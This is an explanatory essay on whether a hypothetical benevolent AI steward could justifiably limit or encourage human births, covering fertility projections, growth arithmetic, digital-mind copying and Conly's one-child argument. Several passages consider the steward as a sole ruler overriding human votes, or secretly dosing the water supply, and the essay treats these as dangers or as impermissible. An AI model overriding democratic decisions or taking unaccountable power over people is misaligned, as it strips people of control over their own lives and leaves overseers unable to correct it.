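# Whether a Benevolent AI Steward Could Justifiably Constrain Human Reproduction

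## The question, the kinds of constraint and where world population is heading

Governments have often tried to influence how many children people have. In the late twentieth century, China and India pushed the number down while Romania pushed it up, and philosophers still argue over whether any ruler may do either. A newer version of the question replaces the ruler with a hypothetical AI steward that understands population, resources and human wellbeing far better than people do, aims at human welfare, and has the power to shape how society runs. Could such a steward be right to limit or raise the number of children people have?

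No existing AI holds power of this kind, but the case is useful because it removes the usual objections to population policy, that the rulers were ignorant or self-serving. If a birth limit would be wrong even from a well-informed and well-meaning steward, it must be wrong for some other reason. Defenders of limits argue that population growth can eventually exceed what any stock of resources can support, and that people who have very large families may harm others. Their opponents answer that the decision to have a child belongs to the person who has it, and that those in power should not base policy on contested views of what makes a life good.

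### Adviser, administrator, ruler

"Power to shape how society runs" covers very different positions. An adviser to governments makes forecasts and recommendations, and ministers and parliaments decide. An administrator carries out laws that humans have passed, and courts can overrule it. A sole ruler makes the rules, and no human body can reverse them. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making power at the top a singleton, and has argued that only something like it could restrain population growth in the long run.)

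Suppose an island has enough groundwater for 10,000 people, and its population is 9,500 and rising. The steward correctly calculates that the wells will fail within a generation unless births decline, and that a tax on third children would lower them enough.

As an adviser, the steward owes the islanders accuracy and candour about how sure it is. They can reject the advice, build a desalination plant or live with the risk. As an administrator, it collects a tax that their parliament has voted for, so parliament bears most of the burden of justifying the tax, but the steward bears some of it too. Human officials miss births, forgive debts and choose to overlook some violations, so a system that registers every pregnancy and collects every payment makes the law harsher than the legislators intended. As a ruler, the steward imposes the tax after the islanders have voted it down. It must then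 justify overriding the vote as well as the tax itself, and a correct calculation about groundwater can at most justify the tax.

Other arguments favour only the ruler. If a hundred islands draw on the same aquifer, each gains by leaving restraint to its neighbours, and good advice to any one island changes little. A power over all hundred could solve the problem, but it could also make a mistake on every island at once, with nobody able to stop it.

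The positions can be hard to tell apart in practice. A government that cannot check its adviser's reasoning may end up always following the advice, which would make the adviser the ruler even though nobody chose that.

### From information to compulsion

The measures vary as much as the stewards do. They can be roughly ordered by how much choice they leave people, and a steward could use each of them to either raise or lower the number of births.

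| Measure | To lower births | To raise births |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lessons on contraception | Lessons on how fertility declines with age |
| Free services | Contraception at the local clinic | Childcare |
| Payments | Cash for accepting sterilization | Grants to parents |
| Fines | China's fees for births above the permitted number | The Soviet tax on childless adults |
| Birth quotas | China's one-child limit | Romania's rule that a woman must have borne a set number of children before she could have an abortion |
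| Physical prevention or compulsion | Forced sterilization in India in the 1970s | Forcing women to carry pregnancies to term |

A constraint on reproduction is any measure that makes it harder or more expensive to choose how many children to have. Fines are the mildest such measure. Information and free services are not constraints, because they widen the choice. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) recommends two kinds of services: family planning, which reduces childbearing, as part of primary health care, and paid parental leave and affordable childcare for countries whose populations have peaked or soon will.

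Payments are a borderline case of constraint. They take nothing directly from a person who declines them, but a grant to parents funded by general taxation leaves the childless poorer by their share of the tax. Most people accept the distinction between a grant and a fine under an ordinary government. The distinction is weaker when a sole ruler distributes all income, because paying 100 to every household with two children creates the same gap between households as fining the rest 100.

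Payments may also achieve little. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) presents Singapore as the place "where money did not help". Its government has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, and fertility fell from 1.24 children per woman a decade ago to 0.87 in 2025. This only suggests that payments don't work, because the 2026 budget came after the 2025 births and nobody knows how many children Singaporeans would have had without incentives. Still, if a rich state spends this much and births keep falling, people will call for stronger measures.

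Stronger measures can raise births quickly, as when Nicolae Ceaușescu suddenly abolished abortion in Romania, but Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, observes that such spikes have rarely turned into sustained increases. Fernandez-Villaverde (2024), in *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, recalls an idea for reducing births from Paul Ehrlich's 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb*, which was to sterilise the population by putting chemicals in the drinking water. No government did it. A steward that controlled the water supply could do it without arresting anyone, so visible violence is a poor measure of how coercive a policy is.

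A measure's place on the ladder also doesn't determine how much it hurts people. A cap of five children restricts almost nobody in a country where most people want two, but a modest fine can make a second child unaffordable for a poor family.

### How demographers count

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime at the current birth rates for each age. Suppose women in their twenties have an average of 0.10 children a year, women in their thirties have 0.06, and nobody else gives birth. The rate is then 10 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.06 = 1.6. Because the rate combines births to women of different ages, it need not match any actual woman's life. If many women postpone having children, it dips for some years even when they end up with as many as their mothers had. Counting the children of women who have turned 50 avoids this distortion, but the economist Jesús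 Fernández-Villaverde points out in an interview with Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that this count is only available decades later.

Replacement fertility is the total fertility rate at which each generation replaces itself. It is a little above two because more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here* puts the British rate at 2.1, since British women bear about 2.06 children for every daughter and 98% of girls live to reproductive age (2.06 ÷ 0.98). The world rate is higher, at 2.21 (2.08 ÷ 0.94), because more girls die young and selective abortion skews the sex ratio in some countries.

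A population does not shrink as soon as fertility falls below that level. In a hypothetical country, people have their children at 30 and die at 90, and each generation has so far been twice the size of the last. Fertility then suddenly drops to about 1.6, so each new generation is three quarters the size of the one before.

| Years after the drop | Under 30 | 30 to 59 | 60 to 89 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
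| 0 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 700 |
| 30 | 300 | 400 | 200 | 900 |
| 60 | 225 | 300 | 400 | 925 |
| 90 | 169 | 225 | 300 | 694 |

World population is projected to climb for sixty years, because large young generations are replacing small old ones, and then to fall faster than it rose. Demographers call the growth caused by a young age structure population momentum. The United Nations attributes 79% of the growth expected up to 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to the youthful age structure left by past growth. Most of that growth would therefore happen even if a steward brought every country to replacement fertility overnight. If a steward raised births instead, the first extra workers would arrive about twenty years later.

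### Two projections

In 2024, the UN projected that the world's population would grow from 8.2 billion that year to a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It estimated world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, with fertility already below 2.1 in more than half of all countries.

In *Terra Incognita*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate lower world fertility than the UN does. The UN's central scenario implies a rate of 2.23 for 2026, just above a global replacement level of about 2.2. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate at most 2.19, just below it. If current trends continue, they expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. These figures come from a news summary of the paper, *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first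 time*.

Part of the disagreement is about how many births have already happened. Aris reports that 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. Thompson reports that the UN expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but the real figure was 230,000. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that some African countries overstate their births.

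Yet a gap of 0.04 children per woman cannot by itself explain a difference of 1.3 billion people. It is smaller than the likely error in the data, as the two economists concede, and Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that the world had probably fallen below replacement in 2023. The bigger dispute is about the coming decades. In the UN's central projection, fertility slowly rises again in the countries where it is now lowest, and the world stays above replacement for about another twenty years. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries and territories since 1950. In 219 of them they found a country-specific downward trend, and none of those trends was levelling off. They expect only a small rebound, as women who postponed children have them later. Their forecast is therefore close to the UN's low scenario, which assumes roughly half a child fewer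 per woman than the central one and has population peaking at 8.95 billion in 2053.

The UN's recent revisions have all moved toward a lower and earlier population peak. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the 2019 edition projected that population would still be growing at 10.9 billion in 2100, the 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition projected a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. The UN now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade ago.

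However, extrapolating a trend requires a reason to expect it to continue, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick have only a conjecture. They find that none of the usual explanations fits and suggest "modernity itself", which they think makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. They add that AI, or a shift in the make-up of the population, could change everything. The lower projection seems more likely to be right for the next thirty years, since many of the women who will become mothers in that time are already alive and recent counts of births are low. Neither projection deserves much confidence for 2100.

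### Why falling fertility does not settle the matter

If births are falling without intervention, a steward that wanted to limit them would seem to have little or nothing to do this century, at least for the world as a whole.

Over longer spans it is not, because no constant fertility rate other than replacement keeps a population stable. If the present global replacement level of 2.2 held, fertility of 2.4 would double the population about every 240 years. AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* reports a calculation by the economist Dean Spears and co-authors that, at a lasting rate of 1.2, only about 26 billion more people would ever be born, after some 120 billion so far. Nobody knows how the population will change after 2100. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) notes that quantitative projections past that date are rare, and that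 no earlier ones had quantified a rebound from low fertility to replacement.

Much longer lives would also change the totals. A stable population equals the number of births per year multiplied by the average length of life. With about 130 million births a year, a life expectancy of 73 years gives 9.5 billion people, and one of 500 years gives 65 billion. If nobody died, replacement fertility would keep adding another generation of the same size about every thirty years, without end. Fertility below replacement would still limit the population, since in the imaginary country above, 400 + 300 + 225 and so on never passes 1,600.

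A closed habitat, such as a settlement on Mars, can support only a limited number of people from the first day. Air, water and food recycling built for 1,000 people will not support 1,300, and those who object to a limit may have nowhere else to go. The settlement could also fail if too few children grew up to run the machinery, so its steward might have reason to restrict births in one decade and encourage them in the next.

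On Earth too, a steward may be more tempted to encourage births than to limit them. Geruso and Spears (2023) argue that a flourishing far future depends on a complex global economy lasting through the next few centuries, and on humanity staying large enough to survive threats that would wipe out a smaller population. On some theories of value, additional happy lives are also good in themselves. A steward that accepted either view would be alarmed by a fertility rate of 1.2.

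The steward could begin by helping people have the children they already want. 华商网's *联合国报告：世界正面临辜负下一代的风险* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a UN Population Fund survey of 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. Of those surveyed, 91% wanted at least one child, and 72% said that economic insecurity stood in the way of having children. Among those aged 35 to 39, 23% of women and 26% of men had fewer children than they wished for. Voluntary measures could help if the obstacles are the ones people name. But some people who want at least one child may want only one, and if every woman in a country had exactly one, its fertility rate would be 1. A steward aiming for a rate of 2.1 would then have to accept the shortfall or pressure people to have more children.

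## The case for coordinated limits: population growth can outrun any resource base

A population that keeps growing by a fixed percentage will eventually exceed the resources that support it. This argument for limiting births still applies when births are falling almost everywhere, because it concerns the next thousand years more than the next fifty. It is separate from the argument about present environmental damage, which concerns harm to others. The dispute is over whether the human population would ever grow like that again, and whether anything short of a world authority could stop the growth if it did.

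### Why modern plenty may not last

Thomas Malthus, an English economist writing around 1800, argued that higher wages would let workers raise more surviving children, whose competition for work would push wages back down. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that the two centuries of rising incomes that seem to refute Malthus occurred only because two checks on population growth happened to hold.

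Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. If the economy grows by 2% a year and the population by 1%, people get richer on average. If the population grew by 3% instead, average income would halve in about 70 years. Biology limits population growth, because a couple can have only about one child a year and the child needs about fifteen years to mature. Most people also want far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly any men do.

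Evolution gave people a desire for sex and an urge to care for children, but with effective contraception these no longer produce large families. People who want many children or dislike contraception leave more descendants, and if they pass these dispositions on, the dispositions should spread. Bostrom thinks culture might spread them faster than genes do. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and averages nine children per woman. Bostrom (2009) adds that the sect has grown even though many members leave. He also says that if social and economic conditions stayed exactly as they are, Malthus "would eventually be vindicated".

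Technology could remove the biological limits on how fast a population grows. Bostrom's main example is uploading, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, the copy would already be an adult, and the number of uploads could double in days.

Beyond population growth, Bostrom fears that competition will favour minds that work without pause over minds that enjoy art, friendship and play. He argues that any country protecting the second kind would fall behind its rivals. Where a larger population brings more power, a country that limited births would fall behind in the same way. Only a singleton could keep such restraints in place, because it has no rivals. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code strong enough to enforce itself, and it might rely more on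 taxes and subsidies than on bans. Bostrom does not claim that the bad outcome is the default, and he warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

His later book *Deep Utopia* (2024), about life after technology has solved humanity's practical problems, adds little to this. It treats population pressure as a threat to lasting abundance but does not analyse in depth how a limit would work or what its drawbacks would be.

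### The arithmetic of growth and of long life

A population growing 1% a year doubles about every 70 years. At that rate, today's 8.2 billion people would become about 172 trillion in 1,000 years, a roughly 21,000-fold increase.

Settling space would help less than it seems. Since nothing travels faster than light, settlers who set out today can within *t* years reach at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light years, and its volume grows with the cube of *t*. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year, the sphere would grow eightfold, while a population growing 1% a year would grow 21,000-fold. The sphere's annual growth rate is 3/*t*, which falls from 1% in year 300 to 0.1% in year 3,000, so any constant rate of population growth, however low, eventually exceeds it.

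One objection is that wealth need not consist of matter, since a song or a cure can serve any number of people. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, an online post listing ways humanity might avoid living near subsistence, includes the possibility that physics or the nature of value allows unlimited economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that known physics is good enough to estimate the limits. Even if knowledge and art could improve forever, every living person needs some energy, so a limit on energy would also limit the population.

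Very long lives make the sums stricter in one way and more lenient in another. If nobody died, replacement fertility would no longer hold numbers steady, but anything below it would still cap them. With one child per couple, a founding generation of N people would lead to a total of N + N/2 + N/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2N. The ceiling rises steeply as couples approach two children:

| Children per couple, over a whole life | Ceiling on total population |
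|---|---|
| 1 | 2N |
| 1.5 | 4N |
| 1.8 | 10N |
| 1.9 | 20N |
| 2 | None |

The ceiling exists only if the numbers in the left-hand column are lifetime totals. If people stayed fertile forever and each couple had one child every hundred years, the population would still double about every 150 years. People could therefore contribute to exponential growth even if they felt they were having children very rarely.

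The arithmetic proves that a population cannot grow at a constant positive rate forever. Growth may still end without anyone imposing a limit, because people may choose to have fewer children, as they are now doing in most countries.

### Minds that can be copied

The argument is strongest for beings that reproduce by copying. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) list a "population policy" as something good government would need in a world with AI far more capable than people. Under this policy, decisions about creating new beings should be coordinated and made with enough foresight to avoid a Malthusian condition and the erosion of political institutions. They are thinking mainly of digital minds, meaning AI programs or uploads whose interests matter morally.

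One argument for limits starts with how rich countries support children. They let people have as many children as they can, and the state supports those whose parents don't support them. This works because nobody can have a thousand children. If parents could create any number of digital offspring, a few people could bankrupt the system by creating far more than they could support.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the same reasoning to a basic income. A city that paid each of its million residents $20,000 a year would spend $20 billion. If digital residents with an equal claim copied themselves until there were a billion of them, an equal share would fall to about $20, which might support a digital mind but not a human. Giving the money to whoever gains most from it would be no better for humans, because a sum that keeps a human alive for a day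 might run a digital mind for a year.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a society with such minds would either have to require would-be parents to meet conditions before creating anyone, or risk the creation of vast numbers of beings who work as hard as possible, receive only what they need to keep working, and are shut down when they stop paying for themselves. They prefer setting conditions, especially if the most productive workers turn out to have little joy in their lives.

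Humans could suffer in the second case even if they had few children themselves. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if firms keep making digital workers until a worker's wage only just covers its hardware and power, wages could fall below what a human needs to survive. The useful limit would be on copying digital workers, because limiting human births would do almost nothing to prevent this.

Copying would also upset elections. A single digital voter that doubled its copies every day would outnumber 8.2 billion humans after 33 days, if it could get the hardware. Bostrom and colleagues see three unattractive responses: refuse equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new voters, or let political power go to whoever can afford the most copies. One version of the first is to make votes heritable, so that anyone who creates a new voter shares their existing vote with it. Bostrom and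 colleagues would also apply this to biological children. A couple with four children would then share two votes among the six of them. This wouldn't discourage anyone from having children, but each member of a large family would have less say.

One proposed condition for creating a mind is that the parent first set aside an endowment large enough to guarantee it an adequate life without help from anyone else. While the economy grows, society could also allow some births without an endowment, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy.

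If a digital mind costs 1,000 dollars a year to run and savings earn 2% above inflation, the endowment needed to support it indefinitely is 50,000 dollars. If the return fell to 0.1% as growth dwindled, it would be a million. The endowment requirement therefore tightens by itself as resources become scarce, and no official has to choose a population target. But it does not keep everyone rich. Parents who cared only about numbers would spend all they had on descendants living at the guaranteed minimum, and over time most of the population might live at that level. Setting the minimum would then become the main decision about how well people live.

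### How much carries over to human births

The endowment rule looks much harsher when applied to human children. At a 2% return, guaranteeing someone $20,000 a year takes $1 million, which few parents have. Today they don't need it, because most children grow up to earn their own living. If machines did nearly all the work, the reason for requiring an endowment would apply to human children too, and the rule would restrict parenthood to the rich. Tradable birth quotas would ration births differently, but they also raise the question of what a fair share is.

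To test whether special rules for digital minds would be unjust, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people would accept the same rules for humans who could reproduce in the same way. They imagine humans who could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Such a society would surely restrict births, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond or by issuing permits. That seems right, but the restriction is justified by how fast these imagined humans reproduce. Real humans reproduce slowly, so the comparison supports limits on copying digital minds but not on ordinary pregnancy.

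Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, draw a similar line. They write that a universal safety net would require rules on digital reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run", and that the ease of copying may justify different rules for digital and biological minds of equal moral status. The differences are large:

| | Copyable digital minds | Human births |
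|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | Days or less, given enough hardware | About 20 years in the fastest-growing communities |
| Public support for offspring | Could collapse almost at once | Could come under strain over generations |
| Elections | One voter could create a majority | A group could become the majority if it kept both its values and its high fertility |
| When a limit would be needed | Before copying is cheap | If sustained growth returns |

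A steward could therefore have a good reason to control copying soon and no comparable reason to control pregnancies. For humans, the argument depends on whether population growth will return.

### Whether large families will take over

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, think that the world's population will probably keep growing. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that genetic differences account for. Most estimates of the heritability of fertility, from studies of twins, adopted children and families, are between 0.2 and 0.4 in countries where small families are the norm. Collins and Page used a heritability of 0.3 in the United Nations' projection model, replacing its assumption that fertility settles around a long-run average.

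The mechanism depends on a quirk of averages. Suppose one woman has no children, another has one and a third has five. They have two each on average, but the average child among the six comes from a family of 4.3, because five of them share one mother. If children partly inherit a tendency toward their parents' family size, the next generation will have somewhat more than two. The equation is

change in fertility per generation = heritability × (average family size as children experience it − average number of children per woman).

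Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent events, which makes the gap in brackets always equal to one child. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, and the equation has no term that stops the increase. In their median projection for 2100, world fertility is 2.21 instead of 1.82, and the population is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

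So far the prediction has failed. It implies a rise of about 0.1 children per decade in countries where families are already small, yet Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's data show births falling nearly everywhere. Collins and Page have a partial defence, since they assumed no new cultural or economic pressures against childbearing and said such pressures could delay the recovery. They also suggest that people who still have large families despite contraception and paid work for women may be the least affected by further changes of the same kind. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute with a few decades of data.

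Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, deny that selection must win even in the long run. Their simplest model counts only women, so replacement means one daughter each. A high-fertility group grows by itself only if

daughters per woman × share of daughters who keep the group's habits > 1.

If women in the group have 1.2 daughters on average and 80% of those daughters stay, each generation is 0.96 times the size of the last, so the group shrinks even though its mothers more than replace themselves. Recruits from outside may not reverse the decline. If women outside the group have 0.33 daughters on average and a quarter of those daughters join, the whole population still eventually shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. At 90% retention, the group would grow by 8% per generation even without recruits.

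Retention matters less for groups with very large families. Women with nine children have about 4.5 daughters each, so a group like the Hutterites could lose three quarters of every generation and still grow. Arenberg and colleagues answer that even high-fertility groups are having fewer children. In 48 mostly poor or middle-income countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births, they compared how many children women born in different years had had by age 30. The number fell in all but two countries. It also fell in all 16 groups when they divided Indian women by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. Among both religious and non-religious women in the United States, those born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children over their lifetimes than those born in the 1940s.

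A small group could still stay both fertile and cohesive, as Arenberg and colleagues accept. Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, expect several such groups. They modelled parents who choose how many children to have and how hard to work at passing on their culture, and fitted the model to American and world data. In the model, religious groups with high fertility and retention gained share until the total population grew. But the world simulation runs for ten generations, and few social habits have stayed stable that long. Vogl, in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, found in data from 40 developing countries that the link between parents' and children's family sizes broke down when fertility began to fall and strengthened later. Today's retention rates may therefore overstate or understate those of the next century.

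If such a group lasts, it could matter surprisingly soon. For example, a group might make up 1% of today's population and grow by 2% a year after losses, while everyone else declines by 0.5% a year.

| Years from now | Growing group (billions) | Everyone else (billions) | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 185 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 300 | 31.2 | 1.8 | 33.0 |

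World population falls for the first 130 years, so a steward looking only at the total would see no sign of trouble. The group growing at 2% a year becomes half of humanity after about 185 years. That growth rate is a modest assumption, since Hanson says that the Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly observant Jews, have long doubled about every twenty years, which is growth of 3.5% a year.

Neither side has shown what will happen after 2100. Inherited differences push fertility up, but for the past half century culture has pushed it down more. For the decline to be permanent, every high-fertility group would have to stop having many children or fail to keep them in the group, which seems a lot to expect. But a return to growth could be centuries away, and Hanson, in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, finds it suspicious that no such recovery appeared during the long declines of ancient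 Greece and Rome.

### Whether only a world authority could hold a limit

Even if growth does return, Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could restrain it is too strong. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, identifies two other things that could in principle stop competition from deciding the future. States might coordinate closely without forming a single government, or defence might become so much easier than attack that a country could ignore what its rivals did.

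Strong defence has the advantage of requiring nobody's agreement. A country of 50 million with secure borders could keep its population stable and rich while a neighbour grew to a billion poor people. Replying to a similar suggestion in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, Hanson said that this protects incomes only in the countries that limit themselves. Most people in the world might still live near subsistence. Whether this justifies a global limit is a moral question, because it depends on whether a country that limits its own population may interfere with how its neighbour's citizens choose to live.

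*Non-Malthusian Scenarios* also suggests that the most populous states may not prevail. A state that spends heavily on raising people has less to spend on machines, and it may fall behind if machines win wars and produce goods. Hanson rejected this as bad growth theory. Yet Bostrom's inference from numbers to power is weakest for humans in a world with a capable AI steward, because machines would then do most of the work and the fighting. The inference is much stronger for digital minds, since the additional population is itself the workforce and possibly the army.

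Distance could make defence harder. If settlers who use every resource to produce more settlers reach new territory first, those who pause to enjoy what they have may find little left to claim. Assadi treats this as a serious possibility, and it is perhaps the best reason to agree on a rule before large-scale settlement of space begins.

### Selection and the option of waiting

Hanson's more basic objection to restraining reproduction is that limits would suppress selection that civilization needs. In his view, the world's cultures have become too similar and face too little competition, so harmful habits can spread unchecked. His leading example is very low fertility. He thinks a competitive economy of rapidly multiplying digital minds would restore the pressure to adapt, even if most of them lived near subsistence. He argues that those who want strict limits on reproduction are accepting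 cultural drift and trusting governments to manage it well.

If a steward stops rival ways of life from outgrowing the one it prefers, and its preference is mistaken, nothing may be left to expose the mistake. Bostrom partly agrees, since he calls a society that bans all experiment undesirable in itself and wants his singleton to allow novelty. But Hanson's remedy selects for whatever multiplies fastest, and a trait can help its bearers multiply while making their lives worse. Competition also doesn't have to depend on birth rates. Firms can fail, voters can dismiss governments, and people can abandon bad ideas. A steward could keep these kinds of competition while limiting population, although it would have to tolerate rivals to its own ideas.

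A more practical reply to the case for limits is that they can wait until growth returns, because human populations change slowly enough to give long warning. In the example of the growing minority, the total reaches its lowest point, 5.3 billion, after about 130 years and then takes another century to double. There is no sign that prosperity alone will bring births back sooner. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, reports that more developed countries now tend to have lower fertility. A limit imposed today would restrict people who are not causing the problem, in order to prevent future growth that may not happen.

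Waiting to set a limit works badly for copyable minds, which could multiply enormously before a parliament could meet. It is also a problem for humans, because by the time growth was obvious, it would probably come from a few identifiable communities, and a limit introduced then would fall mainly on them. They might be numerous enough to vote it down, or the rest of the population might use it to persecute them. Keeping a steward in reserve to act later would also mean giving it the necessary power now, along with the danger of permanent oppression that Bostrom describes. People could instead agree early, while nobody knows whose descendants would be restricted, on a rule that applies to everyone alike but takes effect only if world population passes a certain level.

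## The case from harm: whether anyone has a right to a large family

Other defenders of limits care less about the next thousand years. They argue that people who have large families harm others now, and that nobody has a right to do so. This argument would justify limits set by an ordinary government as much as those set by an AI steward, but only if an extra birth does serious harm.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

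The best-known version of the case from harm is the biologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In a simple example, ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow is worth 100 to the herder who adds it, but it eats grass worth 150 to the group. The owner bears only a tenth of that loss, so adding the cow leaves him 85 better off. If all ten herders add one, each gains 100 and loses 150, which leaves each of them 50 worse off.

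The real subject of Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" was births, as *Population Growth and the Governance of Complex Institutions*, a book chapter on Hardin and his critics, points out. People usually read the essay as being about pastures and fisheries. Hardin thought that parents enjoy their children while everyone shares the burden on land, food and air. He expected appeals to conscience to fail because people who ignored them would leave more descendants. His remedy was coercion that most of the people affected had agreed to.

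In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom reports that people who share a resource can manage it themselves, and that sharing often ends better than this. In experiments, people drawing on a common resource took less and earned more in total once they could talk to each other, even though nothing enforced what they said. Studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also contradict the assumption that governments always protect resources better than the people who use them.

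This is only partly reassuring about population, because the eight billion people who share an atmosphere can't all know each other or keep strangers out, as villagers who share a canal can.

A bigger problem with Hardin's comparison is that a cow earns its owner money, while a child in most countries today costs its parents a great deal. In 1833 William Forster Lloyd, the economist from whom Hardin took the pasture example, likened societies where parents bear the whole cost of a family to enclosed fields, and societies where children support themselves from an early age to open pasture. By that test, much of the world is now enclosed, and births there have fallen without force.

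### Conly's argument

In *One child*, a summary of her book of the same name, the philosopher Sarah Conly (2016) makes a case that does not depend on parents profiting from their children. She asks what could give anyone a right to a second child and considers two answers.

One argument for a right to a large family is that people have a right to whatever they need for a decent life. Conly accepts that people have this right but says it covers only the basics, so a right to food doesn't include lobster and champagne. She doubts that anyone needs children to live well, since many childless people flourish. She argues that even if most people need to be parents, having one child makes them parents. In her book, she considers three interests that might support a right to more children: having biological offspring, having a family, and being treated as no less worthy than others to have one.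 She thinks one child satisfies all three, provided everyone faces the same limit.

The other answer is that people have a right to live by their own values, even when this does them no good. Conly accepts this too, but she says such rights don't extend to seriously harming others. For example, freedom of religion does not cover human sacrifice. People may cause some harm, such as by saying cruel things, but not devastating harm.

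Her factual premise is that having more than one child now contributes to devastating harm. She relies on the UN's 2015 projection of 11.2 billion people in 2100, which she expects to bring water shortages, exhausted soil, extinctions and perhaps hunger. She concludes that nobody currently has a right to a second child. Once the population had fallen to a sustainable size, she would again allow an average of two children per couple.

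Conly uses an analogy with trespass to explain what a government may do about people who exceed the limit. If you walk across a distant corner of my field, you have no right to be there, but if the only way to stop you is to shoot you, I must let you walk. Similarly, people who have no right to a second child still have a right to bodily integrity, so a government may not force them to have abortions or be sterilized, as happened under China's one-child policy. That right would also rule out a steward secretly putting contraceptives in the water supply, even if this caused no pain.

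She argues that fines and taxes are permissible because they only pressure people not to do what they have no right to do. In the book she wants the fines to rise with income. She also values the message a law sends, and accepts that some people will pay the fine and have the child. Governments don't film every citizen to prevent theft, because that would be too intrusive, and it would still be too intrusive if an AI could do it at almost no cost.

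### Whether one birth harms anyone

Three philosophers who reviewed the book admire it and accept much of its reasoning about rights, but they question its inference from claims about a crowded planet to conclusions about a particular family.

One more birth adds about one part in eight billion to the world's population, and no specific harm, such as a drought, could be traced to it. Sebo (2017), in *Review of "One Child"*, therefore asks which harm principle Conly is using. Her argument fails if a government may restrict people only to stop harm that each of them does individually, so she needs a principle that also lets governments restrict acts that do harm only in combination.

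Conly supports such a principle mainly with an example of murder in which ten people each give their grandmother a ninth of a lethal dose of poison. Any nine of the doses would have killed her, so no one person's dose was necessary, yet the law holds all ten guilty. Sebo finds the broader principle plausible but thinks this case is too unlike climate change to establish it. Unlike parents of two children, the poisoners are few, act together, and intend the death.

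Leaded petrol is a closer comparison. No single car poisoned a child with lead, but governments were right to ban the fuel. This supports a government's power to regulate without showing that any individual driver did wrong. Sebo likewise points out that Conly could defend a limit without proving that parents of two behave badly. But nearly everything people do adds a little to some large harm, and a principle that covered all of it would let a steward regulate heating, travel and diet in every detail. The principle therefore has to take account of how much a restriction burdens people and whether a milder one would work as well. Forgoing a wanted child is a much greater burden than giving up leaded petrol was.

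### Why one child, and why children at all

Magnusson, in another review titled *One child* (2016), objects that Conly barely defends the number one. Even a limit of two would eventually shrink the population, because some people have fewer children than they are allowed. If 15% of women had no children, 20% had one and 65% had two, the fertility rate would be 1.5. To justify forbidding second children, Conly would have to show that this decline is too slow.

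The harm a child does to the environment also depends on how the child will live. A common formula is

impact = population × affluence × technology,

where affluence means consumption per person and technology means the damage per unit of consumption. If people in one country each do ten times as much damage as people in another, one birth in the first adds as much as ten in the second. Magnusson concludes that a limit of one may be needlessly strict in poor countries and too lax in rich ones.

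A third review, Hedberg's *One Child*, raises a related worry about race. A worldwide limit would change life most where fertility is highest, mainly in Africa, and least in Europe and North America. Conly herself says people in countries with easy access to contraception are the worst contributors to emissions. A uniform rule would therefore demand the most from people who have done the least damage. Hedberg fears it would also suggest that Africans in particular need controlling.

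One objection to limiting family size is that consumption should be limited first. Conly thinks it naive to expect people to consume less voluntarily. Magnusson replies that it is just as naive to expect them to have fewer children voluntarily, and that if coercion is necessary, it should start with something people value less than having children. He cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's suggestion that we consider a one-burger or one-flight-a-year policy before a one-child policy.

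Hedberg agrees with Conly that people are more willing to have fewer children than to consume less. The record since 2016 supports them, since fertility has fallen nearly everywhere while few electorates have voted to become poorer. But this evidence also weakens Conly's case for fining people who have large families, because fines are less necessary when people willingly choose small ones.

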